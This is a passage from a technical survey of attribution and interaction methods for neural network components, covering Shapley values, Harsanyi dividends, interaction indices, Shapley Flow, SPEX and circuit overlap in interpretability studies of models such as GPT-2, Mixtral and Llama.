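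In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou scored Inception-v3's filters by how much each one helped an attacker who makes invisible changes to images. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. They caution that an attacker who knew which filters were gone could design a new attack. The edited network has its own table, in which other filters may help the attacker as the removed ones did.

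These experiments support the Shapley value as a way to choose groups of components to remove. They don't show that a filter with twice the score contributed twice as much, since any method that ranked the filters in the same order would have passed the same tests.

### Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the same sampling, which they call multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, to several kinds of network. Their smallest networks classified handwritten digits with one hidden layer of up to 200 neurons. Some used regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values, out of 200, reduced accuracy to chance in the regularised networks but only to 50% in the unregularised ones, where the work was spread over more neurons. When an unregularised network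 had about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, the size of a neuron's weights was almost uncorrelated with its Shapley value.

The largest case Dixit and colleagues studied was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight alternative blocks, called experts, and the model uses two of them for each token. The players were the 256 experts, and the tasks were arithmetic, naming the language of a sentence and recalling capital cities. The estimates used 1,000 random orders and took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor, even after they had compressed the model to 4-bit precision.

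One expert in an early layer stood out on every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, whereas removing the seven others in its layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove while the model solved school mathematics problems. The model normally scored about 65% on these problems. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert.

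The scores were less reliable at the bottom of the ranking. Removing the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the five lowest reduced it by an average of 4%. Some of the mismatch may come from the change of task, since word problems require more than arithmetic, and redundancy among the five may also contribute. Dixit and colleagues note that individual scores cannot show whether two units have overlapping functions.

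They also applied the method to a network that generates pictures of faces. Because the Shapley value is additive across outputs, the same ablations yield a separate score for every pixel, giving a map of where each of the network's 1,987 filters contributed. When they removed a cluster of filters that contributed to teeth, the network generated a smile with closed lips rather than leaving a hole in the picture. The maps correctly showed where those filters contributed, but could not be used to predict what the remaining filters would generate in their place.

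### Queries, keys and values

With only a few players, the calculation is cheap enough to repeat for every attention head. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. They run the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt and let each of the three inputs come from either run. This gives eight combinations. For each one, they measure how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. They get that direction by running the two answer words through the model on their own. If S_QK is the score when the query and key are clean and the value is corrupted, and so on, the query's share is

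φ_Q = ⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV)

The three shares add up to S_QKV − S_∅, the total change in the head's score. Unlike an attribution graph with frozen attention, this division can credit the inputs that determine where a head attends.

In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, the query had the largest share for the name-mover heads, and the key had the largest for the S-inhibition heads. These shares may depend partly on the choice of prompts. If the prompts differ only in the repeated name, the keys and values at the earlier names do not change and are therefore dummy players, so the query of a name-mover head would get nearly all the credit, however much the keys and values usually contribute. The analysis also covers only the last token position and ignores normalisation.

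Saurez and colleagues use the shares as weights when they trace importance back to earlier components. The resulting circuits scored close to those from gradient methods on standard benchmarks, usually slightly below those from edge attribution patching with averaged gradients. These benchmarks test the whole procedure, so they provide little evidence about the three-way split itself.

The split also depends on what counts as a player. Suppose for simplicity that a head's output is the product q·k·v and that all three factors rise from 0 to 1. If each factor is a player, each gets ⅓, so q and k, the two inputs that direct attention, get ⅔ together. If the attention weight q·k is a single player, it gets ½.

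### When integrated gradients gives the same answer

The Shapley value can also be written as an integral, which makes it possible to say when it agrees with integrated gradients. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced the necessary tool, the multilinear extension, in 1972. Let each component i stay intact with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and let F be the expected output:

F(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) · (product of pᵢ for i in S) · (product of 1 − pⱼ for j not in S)

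where the sum runs over all subsets S. F matches the table when every probability is 0 or 1, and it is multilinear. The last section's argument for multilinear functions therefore applies to F, and component i's Shapley value is the average slope of F with respect to pᵢ as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) dt

For the three heads, F = c(a + b − ab), where a, b and c are the probabilities that A, B and C stay intact. When all three equal t, the slope is t − t² for A and B and 2t − t² for C. At t = 0 all three slopes are 0, which are the keep-one effects. At t = 1 they are 0, 0 and 1, which are the remove-one effects. Averaged over t from 0 to 1, the slopes are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. For any t between 0 and 1, the slopes are the weights that COAR would find, given enough data, if each head had a chance t of staying intact. At t = ½, for example, they are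 ¼, ¼ and ¾.

The integral is integrated gradients applied to F. When a researcher applies integrated gradients to the network's own function, the calculation passes through partly active components instead of random mixtures of intact and ablated ones. The two calculations agree if

- the output is multilinear in the components' activations, and
- all the activations rise in step, each in a straight line from its baseline to its final value.

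Both conditions hold for the inputs of the toy network d = a + b − ab. An output of p²q breaks the multilinearity condition, and the earlier pair of neurons u = x and w = x² with output u·w breaks the condition about rising in step. The two methods can still agree when the conditions fail. For example, both give half of the total to each of the two interchangeable components of the saturated function. But in a transformer, softmax, normalisation and the MLP blocks all break multilinearity, so there is no general reason to expect the two methods to give the same scores.

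Integrated gradients can still be understood as an average over orders of players, but the players now form a continuum in which no single player has noticeable weight. Aumann and Shapley (1968) studied such games in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*. In a random order, the players ahead of any given player are a representative sample of the whole population. The calculation only has to consider such samples as they grow from nothing to everyone, so a straight line is enough.

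The Shapley value can be applied to a network by cutting each input's change into m equal steps, treating every step as a player, and adding up the scores of each input's steps. For the output p²q, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, p's score is ½ when m = 1, which is its ordinary Shapley value. The score rises to 7/12 when m = 2 and approaches the integrated-gradients value of ⅔ as m grows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) states this limit for functions that satisfy basic regularity conditions.

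### Components that feed one another

The calculations so far treat components as a flat list of players, and the table v does not record which component feeds which. Suppose that A passes a signal to B, and B passes it on to the output. With recomputed activations, the output is 1 if both are intact and 0 otherwise, so A and B get ½ each. If A and B instead ran in parallel, and a later component required both signals, the table and the scores would be the same. The symmetry axiom requires equal credit for A and B in both networks, although in the chain everything B does depends on A.

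The scores in a chain also depend on how finely the analyst divides it. Adding a third component that only copies the signal lowers the first two components' scores from ½ to ⅓, although the network computes the same thing. An attention head could therefore lose credit because the analyst split the MLP block after it into two parts.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg studied this problem for input features that affect one another. In their example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, and both affect whether the pavement is wet, but the model responds directly only to the sprinkler and the wetness. A method that changes each feature separately gives the season no credit, while asymmetric Shapley values give it all the credit. A third method divides the credit between the season and its consequences, so a feature's score falls when the analyst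 adds its consequences to the causal graph.

Their solution, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the edges of the graph. It considers every boundary that separates the source of the graph from the output, and requires that

- the credits of the edges crossing any boundary sum to the whole change in output;
- an edge that crosses several boundaries gets the same credit at each;
- an edge that never changes the output gets zero;
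- credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the credits for each model.

The list omits symmetry because the method works with ordered sequences of updates instead of sets of players. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg prove that exactly one division of credit satisfies these axioms. In this division, the credit entering any intermediate node equals the credit leaving it.

#### The algorithm on a chain

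The algorithm is a depth-first search, which follows each route all the way to the output before it tries the next one. Take a chain X → A → Y, where A = 2X and Y = 3A, and let X go from 0 to 1. The algorithm

1. starts with every node at its baseline, so that X, A and Y are all 0, and then sets X to 1;
2. follows the edge X → A, which lets A read the new X and changes A from 0 to 2;
3. follows the edge A → Y, which changes Y from 0 to 6;
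4. credits this change of 6 to every edge on the route, so both edges get 6;
5. goes back to look for edges it has not yet followed, and stops because there are none.

Each edge receives credit for the whole effect. The two credits are not meant to be added, because they belong to different boundaries. Inserting another copying node would create another edge with a credit of 6 and leave the existing credits unchanged. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg checked this on a chain of four identical variables. Shapley Flow showed the influence along the whole chain, while the node-scoring methods each missed part of it.

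When a node has several outgoing edges, the algorithm averages each edge's credit over the orders in which it can follow them. Suppose X also has a direct edge to Y, and Y is now 1 if it receives a signal from either X or A. Whichever route the algorithm follows first produces the whole change in Y, so X → Y, X → A and A → Y each get a credit of ½. The credits add up to 1 at each boundary, one just after X and one just before Y.

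The depth-first rule excludes some of the orders that an ordinary Shapley value over paths would include, so splitting a route further downstream does not give its first edge more credit. For example, suppose an output is 1 if any of three paths is on, and two of the paths start with the same edge from X to A. An ordinary Shapley value gives each path ⅓, so the edge to A gets ⅔. Shapley Flow only uses orders in which the two paths through A both come before the third path or both come after it, so the edge to A gets ½ and each path through it gets ¼.

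#### Use inside neural networks

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg tested Shapley Flow only on graphs of input variables, using synthetic data, a health survey and census records. In linear models, where the right answers are known, it recovered both direct and indirect effects without error. They did not apply it to the components of a neural network, and they present conductance and DeepLIFT as methods for that purpose. These methods rely on assumptions of linearity and continuity that Shapley Flow avoids.

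A network would be easier to analyze than a health survey in one respect, because its graph and the function at each node are known exactly. For the survey, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg had to draw a simplified causal graph and estimate its functions from data. But the number of paths in a network makes the method difficult to apply. The method averages over many depth-first searches, each of which follows every path from input to output, and GPT-2 small has at least 10¹⁷ paths. Combining the components into ten groups would leave at most 1,024 paths, but the credits would then apply only to the groups.

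## Scores for pairs and larger groups of components

The Shapley value gives each of two attention heads ½ whether both are required to produce the output or either one is enough. An engineer can delete one head without changing the output only in the second case, but the scores don't show which case applies. A separate score for the interaction between the heads distinguishes the two cases.

### Harsanyi dividends

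The most basic score for a group is its Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. It is what the group adds beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups within it:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S)

where the sum runs over all subsets S of T. Mathematicians call the conversion from v to d the Möbius transform. A single component's dividend is its keep-one effect. A pair's dividend is its interaction, measured with everything else ablated. For two heads that produce an output of 1 through an AND or an OR gate, the dividends are:

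| Group | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

The dividends of all non-empty groups sum to the total change in output, so they are complete without splitting any interaction. They also preserve the whole table, because v(S) equals v(∅) plus the dividends of all non-empty groups inside S. In the IOI task, the dividends are 4.93 for the position signal, 2.17 for the token signal and −0.39 for the pair, which sum to the joint effect of 6.71.

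These dividends are the weights on the simple tables in the last section's uniqueness proof, so the Shapley value splits each one equally among the group's members:

φᵢ = Σ d(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over every group T that contains i. In the OR gate, each head gets 1 from its own dividend and −½ from the pair's. The last section's example, in which the output requires head C and at least one of A and B, has dividends of +1 for A and C, +1 for B and C, and −1 for all three. Head A therefore gets ½ − ⅓ = 1/6, and C gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = 2/3. The dividends show where these fractions come from. C works with either A or B, and having both adds nothing.

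Dividends describe redundancy clumsily when many components can replace one another. If any one of eight heads is enough, all 255 non-empty groups have a dividend of +1 or −1. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, use a second score that suits this case. They call the dividend an AND interaction and define an OR interaction by the mirror-image formula, which starts from the intact network:

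I_OR(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(N without S)

Applying this formula to the whole table gives the remove-one effects of single components and the cross-interactions of larger groups. The eight interchangeable heads then have only one non-zero score, +1 for the whole group, but an AND gate now needs three scores, 1, 1 and −1. Cheng and colleagues therefore split each output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that leaves the fewest large interactions. In their image classifiers, about 22 interactions per handwritten digit and 46 per photograph had a substantial effect on the output. These interactions are between parts of the input, and whether one counts as AND or OR depends partly on how the output was split.

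### Stopping at pairs

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads but about 2 × 10⁴³ groups, so a readable list of scores has to stop at some group size. An index must then either drop the dividends of larger groups or assign them to smaller ones. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists conversion formulas for several indices that treat these dividends differently.

- The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages a pair's interaction over all contexts, giving each size of context equal weight. A group T passes d(T)/(|T| − 1) to each pair inside it.
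- The Shapley-Taylor index leaves the dividends below the chosen maximum size unchanged. It divides each larger dividend equally among the subgroups of maximum size.
- Faith-Shap fits the table as closely as possible with scores for groups up to the maximum size, using the same weights as KernelSHAP and matching the empty and full sets exactly.

Suppose that an output of 1 requires three heads together. The only non-zero dividend is then +1 for the triple. Stopping at pairs gives:

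| Index | Each head | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index is simple to interpret because a pair's score is its average interaction and a single head's score is its Shapley value. However, it does not satisfy completeness, because it counts the same dividend several times across heads and pairs.

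Shapley-Taylor is complete, but when it stops at pairs, a single head's score is only its keep-one effect. The pair scores contain all the information about other contexts.

Faith-Shap is complete and gives the best predictions of the table under its weights. With two of the three heads intact, the true output is 0, while Faith-Shap predicts 1/6 and Shapley-Taylor predicts 1/3. However, Faith-Shap gives each head a negative score even though no head ever lowers the output. If only single components are scored, not pairs, all three indices equal the Shapley value.

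### The parity of three inputs

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues that signed pair scores are inadequate even when calculated exactly. Researchers usually read a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The paper's counterexample is a function of three binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Random bits replace absent inputs.

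If any input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v(S) = ½ unless all three inputs are present. Each individual input and each pair has a dividend of 0. The triple has a dividend of +½ when the true output is 1 and −½ when it is 0. Here v is the previous example multiplied by ½ or −½, plus a constant, so the Shapley interaction index for each pair is +¼ or −¼.

The paper reports a pair score of 0 for both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. This is correct if the methods also score triples. If they score only pairs, the table above implies pair scores of magnitude 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 for Faith-Shap.

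A pair score therefore either omits the three-way effect or includes a share of it whose sign depends on the output. The three inputs are always jointly necessary, but under the usual reading they would count as redundant whenever the output is 0. This problem arises partly because v measures the output itself. If v measured the accuracy of the prediction instead, the triple's dividend and the pair scores would always be positive.

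More generally, averaging over contexts can cancel out interactions of opposite sign. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of the heads A, B and C are intact, and 0 otherwise. With C ablated, A and B form an AND gate, and their interaction is +1. With C intact, either A or B is enough, and their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, the same score as for two heads that never affect each other.

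In a remark on the theorem, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* describes the result as an exact failure on this example, not a universal impossibility. The same failure occurs whenever all the interaction belongs to groups of three or more, and other cases need their own analysis. The result also depends on the random baseline. If zeros replaced absent inputs and all three inputs were 1, each pair would have a dividend of −2. With the random baseline, a complete list of dividends still describes the parity function correctly, giving 0 to each pair and the whole effect to the triple. The theorem is therefore more an argument against stopping at pairs than against numerical scores in general.

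### A profile of uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

The paper's alternative, Stochastic Hi-Fi, describes each component with several numbers. It looks at how much the component improves the output in every context, and takes three of these gains: the smallest, the largest and the keep-one effect. From these it defines

- uniqueness: U = smallest gain
- redundancy: R = keep-one effect − smallest gain
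- synergy: S = largest gain − keep-one effect

The three parts add up to the component's largest gain. Each head in an OR gate has the profile (U, R, S) = (0, 1, 0), and each head in an AND gate has (0, 0, 1). A head whose effect is 1 in every context has (1, 0, 0).

For each pair, the method records the largest positive interaction in any context as synergy and the size of the largest negative one as redundancy. It keeps the two scores separate, so opposite interactions no longer cancel. In the example where two of three heads are needed, every pair scores 1 on both. A single head's profile is less informative here because it shows no redundancy. The head's gain is 0 when it is alone, 1 when one other head is intact and 0 when both others are, which gives the profile (0, 0, 1).

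These profiles do not divide the output among components, and each number is an extreme that may occur in only one context. In tests on a network trained on artificial data with known structure, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for the synergy of pairs, but at only 0.19 for the redundancy of single features and 0.26 for the redundancy of pairs. The method estimated redundancy poorly, although its main purpose is to distinguish redundancy from synergy.

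The paper also reports that its profiles captured up to 411 times as much interaction as pair scores did in networks trained on the parity task. The theorem implies a factor of only 2 for the Shapley interaction index, since it compares a synergy of ½ with a pair score of ¼. The reported factor may be larger because pair scores of +¼ and −¼ cancel when averaged over inputs.

#### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

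*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* found the true extremes for ten heads from the IOI circuit, using the full table of 1,024 subsets mentioned in the last section. Some of the results, in units of logit difference, are:

| Head | Class | Keep-one | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
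| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 do not raise the logit difference when the other nine are ablated, but each raises it by at least 0.44 in its best context. The result for head 4.11 fits its role of providing input to the induction heads. Its synergy with induction head 5.5 is 0.28, and their redundancy is zero.

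The paper describes heads like these as nearly invisible to ordinary patching. This is true only of keep-one tests, because heads that others depend on often have large remove-one effects. Keep-one effects also depend on which heads are in the table. In the paper's extension to 26 heads, the keep-one effect of head 8.6 falls from 0.47 to 0.02 because more of the heads it works with are ablated.

Other pairs fit the known circuit too. Induction head 5.5 has an average synergy of 0.38 with the four S-inhibition heads it feeds, and almost no redundancy. It has a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy with duplicate-token head 3.0, which makes sense because both heads detect the same repeated name. But the paper's claim that heads of the same class are mainly redundant does not match its figures. Pairs of name-movers average 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy, and pairs of S-inhibition heads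 average 0.20 for synergy and 0.04 for redundancy.

A head can also have a high redundancy score because it lowers the logit difference in some contexts. Head 9.6 has the highest score in the table because it lowers the logit difference by 1.21 in its worst context, whereas a perfect substitute would only reduce its gain to zero. In the 26-head extension, pairs of a negative name-mover and an S-inhibition head appear strongly redundant, with redundancy exceeding synergy by 0.88 on average. This is probably because the negative name-movers depend on head 8.6, as described earlier, and the pair measure counts that dependence as redundancy.

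### How much interaction lies beyond pairs

Scoring only pairs of components would lose little if larger groups added almost nothing. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests on groups of three. The model was Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The experiment used eight triplets of learned features from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven triplets were related to the same biological pathway, and one combined two pathways. Kendiukhov ablated every combination of the three features in 200 cells and measured the effect on features in layer 17.

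For three features A, B and C, the redundancy ratio is

|effect of removing all three| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

and additive effects would give a ratio of 1. It averaged 0.59 for the same-pathway triplets and was 0.56 for the mixed one. In an earlier study of pairs, the median was 0.74. Of 5,000 measured effects on layer 17 features, 94% were smaller for the triplet than the sum of the separate effects, and only seven were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as groups get larger and that the model has no gates that need several features at once.

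The second conclusion does not follow from ablations of an intact network. Removing one input of an AND gate switches it off, so removing both does no further damage, and the ratio is ½. A chain in which each feature feeds the next gives the same result, and these features came from successive layers. Features that back each other up give a ratio above 1. A low ratio shows that the damage from the three removals overlaps, which could mean that the features need one another.

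The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 is also limited evidence about larger groups, because pairwise overlap alone would lower the ratio. If every pair has a ratio of r and there is no three-way interaction, removing all three features gives a ratio of 2r − 1, since each pair's overlap is subtracted once. With r = 0.74, that would be 0.48. The observed 0.59 is higher, which implies a three-way term of about +11% of the summed effects. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different sets of features. Also, Kendiukhov measured effects in units of the spread between cells, and ratios in these units can differ from 1 even when the underlying changes are additive.

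These results may not carry over to language models. Kendiukhov tested eight triplets, chosen mostly for their shared biology, in one model of gene activity, and calls for replication in other models. The name-movers and backups in GPT-2 small are a clear counterexample, since their joint effect was almost twice the sum of their separate effects.

### Searching for a few large interactions

Testing every group for interactions becomes impractical as the groups get larger. For 144 heads, there are 487,344 triples and about 17 million groups of four. Sparse methods assume that only a few interactions are large and try to find them without testing the rest.

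Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for Fourier coefficients instead of dividends:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(S)

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets S, and |S ∩ T| is the number of T's components that are intact. With two components, F({1, 2}) is a quarter of their interaction, or +¼ for an AND gate and −¼ for an OR gate. With more components, it is a quarter of the pair's average interaction when each other component has a 50% chance of staying intact. Fourier coefficients tolerate measurement noise better than dividends. The dividend of a ten-component group adds and subtracts 1,024 measurements, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over the table.

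The search works as follows. SPEX

1. chooses a structured set of ablations that sorts the coefficients into bins and reveals the sum of the coefficients in each bin;
2. repeats these ablations with certain components switched from intact to ablated or the reverse, which flips the sign of every coefficient whose group contains an odd number of the switched components;
3. looks for bins with only one large coefficient and works out its group from the pattern of sign flips;
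4. subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other bins and repeats the search.

For example, switching only component 1 flips the sign of F({1, 2}) but not of F({2}). Testing each component this way would take many repetitions, so SPEX switches components in patterns from an error-correcting code. The number of repetitions then grows only with the logarithm of n.

For 100 inputs, there are about 75 million possible groups of five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five inputs. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on up to about 1,000 words, sentences or image patches, but not on internal components. They warn that it can fail if the large interactions are not sparse.

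ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs. It ablates random subsets, trains a set of decision trees to predict the results, and converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy in the tests. Decision trees work well because large interactions tend to build on smaller ones. In two tasks, Butler and colleagues found that when a group had a large coefficient, so did more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member.

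This pattern can occur even when the dividends do not build up this way. An output that requires three components together has only one non-zero dividend, but its eight Fourier coefficients all have size 1/8. Trees have more difficulty if the output is 1 when an odd number of components are intact and 0 otherwise. Apart from the constant, the only non-zero coefficient is then the one for the whole group, and there are none for smaller groups to lead the trees to it. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method does worse on sparse interactions without such a hierarchy.

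#### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set random subsets of heads to zero in three layers at a time, from the beginning, middle or end of the model, and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to remove.

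At three levels of pruning, the network answered new questions more accurately with the heads ProxySPEX selected than with those chosen by a linear model without interactions, or with the best of 5,000 random selections. This is practical evidence that interactions between heads matter when several are removed at once, although the test covers only one subject and compares ProxySPEX with few alternatives.

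Interactions accounted for more of the fitted variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer cannot receive each other's outputs, so these interactions must come from how later parts of the model combine those outputs. The published breakdown separates single-head effects from interactions within and across layers, but not pairs from larger groups, so it does not show how much of the interaction in Llama involves more than two heads.

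## Circuits that share components, and several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often want a list of the components behind a behaviour, called a circuit, rather than a score for every component or group. Each component is either in the circuit or not, so there is no credit to divide, but overlap still causes two problems. One component can belong to the circuits for several behaviours, and researchers then learn little about any one of those behaviours from its presence. Several different circuits can also each be enough to produce the same behaviour, so a researcher who reports only one leaves out the others.

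### Faithful, minimal and complete circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, list three criteria for a good circuit, which they take from Wang and colleagues' work on the IOI task. Let v(S) again be the output when only the components in S are intact, and N the whole network. A circuit C is

- faithful if v(C) is close to v(N), so that C reproduces the model's behaviour with everything else ablated;
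- minimal if it has no components it could do without (in practice, researchers look for the smallest faithful circuit);
- complete if it contains every component that the model uses for the behaviour.

This completeness is a property of the circuit, not of the scores. Wang and colleagues tested it by comparing v(C without K) with v(N without K) for various sets of heads K.

Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce an output of 1. There are three faithful circuits:

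| Circuit | Faithful | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| A and B | yes | no | yes |

The first circuit fails the completeness test because removing A from it lowers the output to 0, while removing A from the model leaves the output at 1. A and B are interchangeable in the network, so a minimal circuit includes one of them arbitrarily, just as ACDC and Edge Pruning arbitrarily keep one input to an OR gate. If a behaviour needs one head from each of ten such pairs, the complete circuit has all 20 heads, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits. Each minimal circuit shares no heads with the one that includes the other head from every pair.

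Most search methods aim only for the first two properties. Mondorf and colleagues, for example, learn a mask that keeps as few activations as possible while preserving the output, and acknowledge that this does not guarantee completeness.

### One component in several circuits

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave encouraging early evidence that circuits share components. It compared the IOI task with a task about coloured objects, using GPT-2 Medium. In the second task, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and copy a different word from earlier in the text.

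Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 were in both. The IOI circuit also had three S-inhibition heads and a negative name-mover. The other circuit instead had three heads that collect information about which object the question concerns. The S-inhibition heads were also active on questions about coloured objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. The model answered only 49.6% of these questions correctly, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act more as they do in the IOI task. This is better evidence than the overlap, because knowledge of one circuit led to a successful prediction about another task.

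However, two tasks can also share a component because every task needs it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this with less closely related tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. It covers five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, the procedure

1. scores every unit on each of 1,000 examples and keeps the top 10% as that example's circuit;
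2. puts a unit in the task's circuit if it appears in at least half of the example circuits;
3. measures consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit;
4. measures specificity as the fall in the task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit, minus the average fall after ablating the other five circuits.

The scores came from EAP-IG and relevance patching. EAP-IG is the averaged-gradient method for connections, applied here to components. Relevance patching holds attention patterns and normalisation constant when it computes gradients.

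| Units | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the same components recurred across examples, but ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit. The components were still important, since for most tasks ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the same number of random components of the same types. Results were similar with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

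The choice of units explains part of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and an example's circuit can include 24 components. EAP-IG selected MLP blocks for nearly all of these, so any two circuits had to overlap heavily. But the Llama and Qwen circuits had more heads than MLP blocks on most tasks, and their average specificity under EAP-IG was also close to zero, between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

A further experiment separated the components shared by two circuits from those found in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. For addition, though, the exclusive components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

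In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. The labels of the heads give their layer and number:

- L4H10 directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a pattern called an attention sink.
- L9H21 split its attention between this marker (42%) and the body of the prompt (39%). In multiple-choice tasks, it attended strongly to the answer labels.
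- L15H18 directed 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the words that mattered for the task. The names received 47% of its attention in the IOI task, and the digits received 34% in addition.

These look like general-purpose heads, but the only evidence is where they attend on 16 prompts per task, without results from ablating each head. The study also does not establish what the 14 MLP blocks do.

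Smaller units give more specific circuits, but these circuits vary from example to example. In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B that used learned features as the units, 256 features recurred across IOI examples. Ablating them left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each example's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The recurring features seem to encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A circuit that keeps only the features common to all examples can therefore omit the ones that perform the task.

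#### Overlap is a poor guide to function

Two circuits can share many components without being able to perform each other's tasks. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small transformer on ten string operations and found a circuit of individual activations for each one. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols shared 42% of their combined activations, more than most pairs. Yet the reversing circuit solved only 1% of swapping problems, and the swapping circuit solved 27% of reversing problems. The circuits for repeating and copying a string shared only 27% of their combined activations, but the repeating circuit solved 90% of copying problems, while the copying circuit solved no repeating problems.

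The circuits for repeating and reversing solved 6% and 0%, respectively, of problems that require doubling the last symbol, but a circuit that combined the activations of both solved 78%. However, the combined circuit solved only 10% of reversing problems, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone. Adding components can thus disable a circuit as well as extend it, as one would expect when components interact. Some of the drop in reversing performance may come from the baseline, because Mondorf and colleagues set everything outside the combined circuit to its average value on repeating problems.

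### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different mean that the model uses different mechanisms. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model saw a sequence of random words in which five words later reappeared in the same order, and it had to predict the word that had followed them the first time. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control that sampled from all the bands. They ran the search method ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

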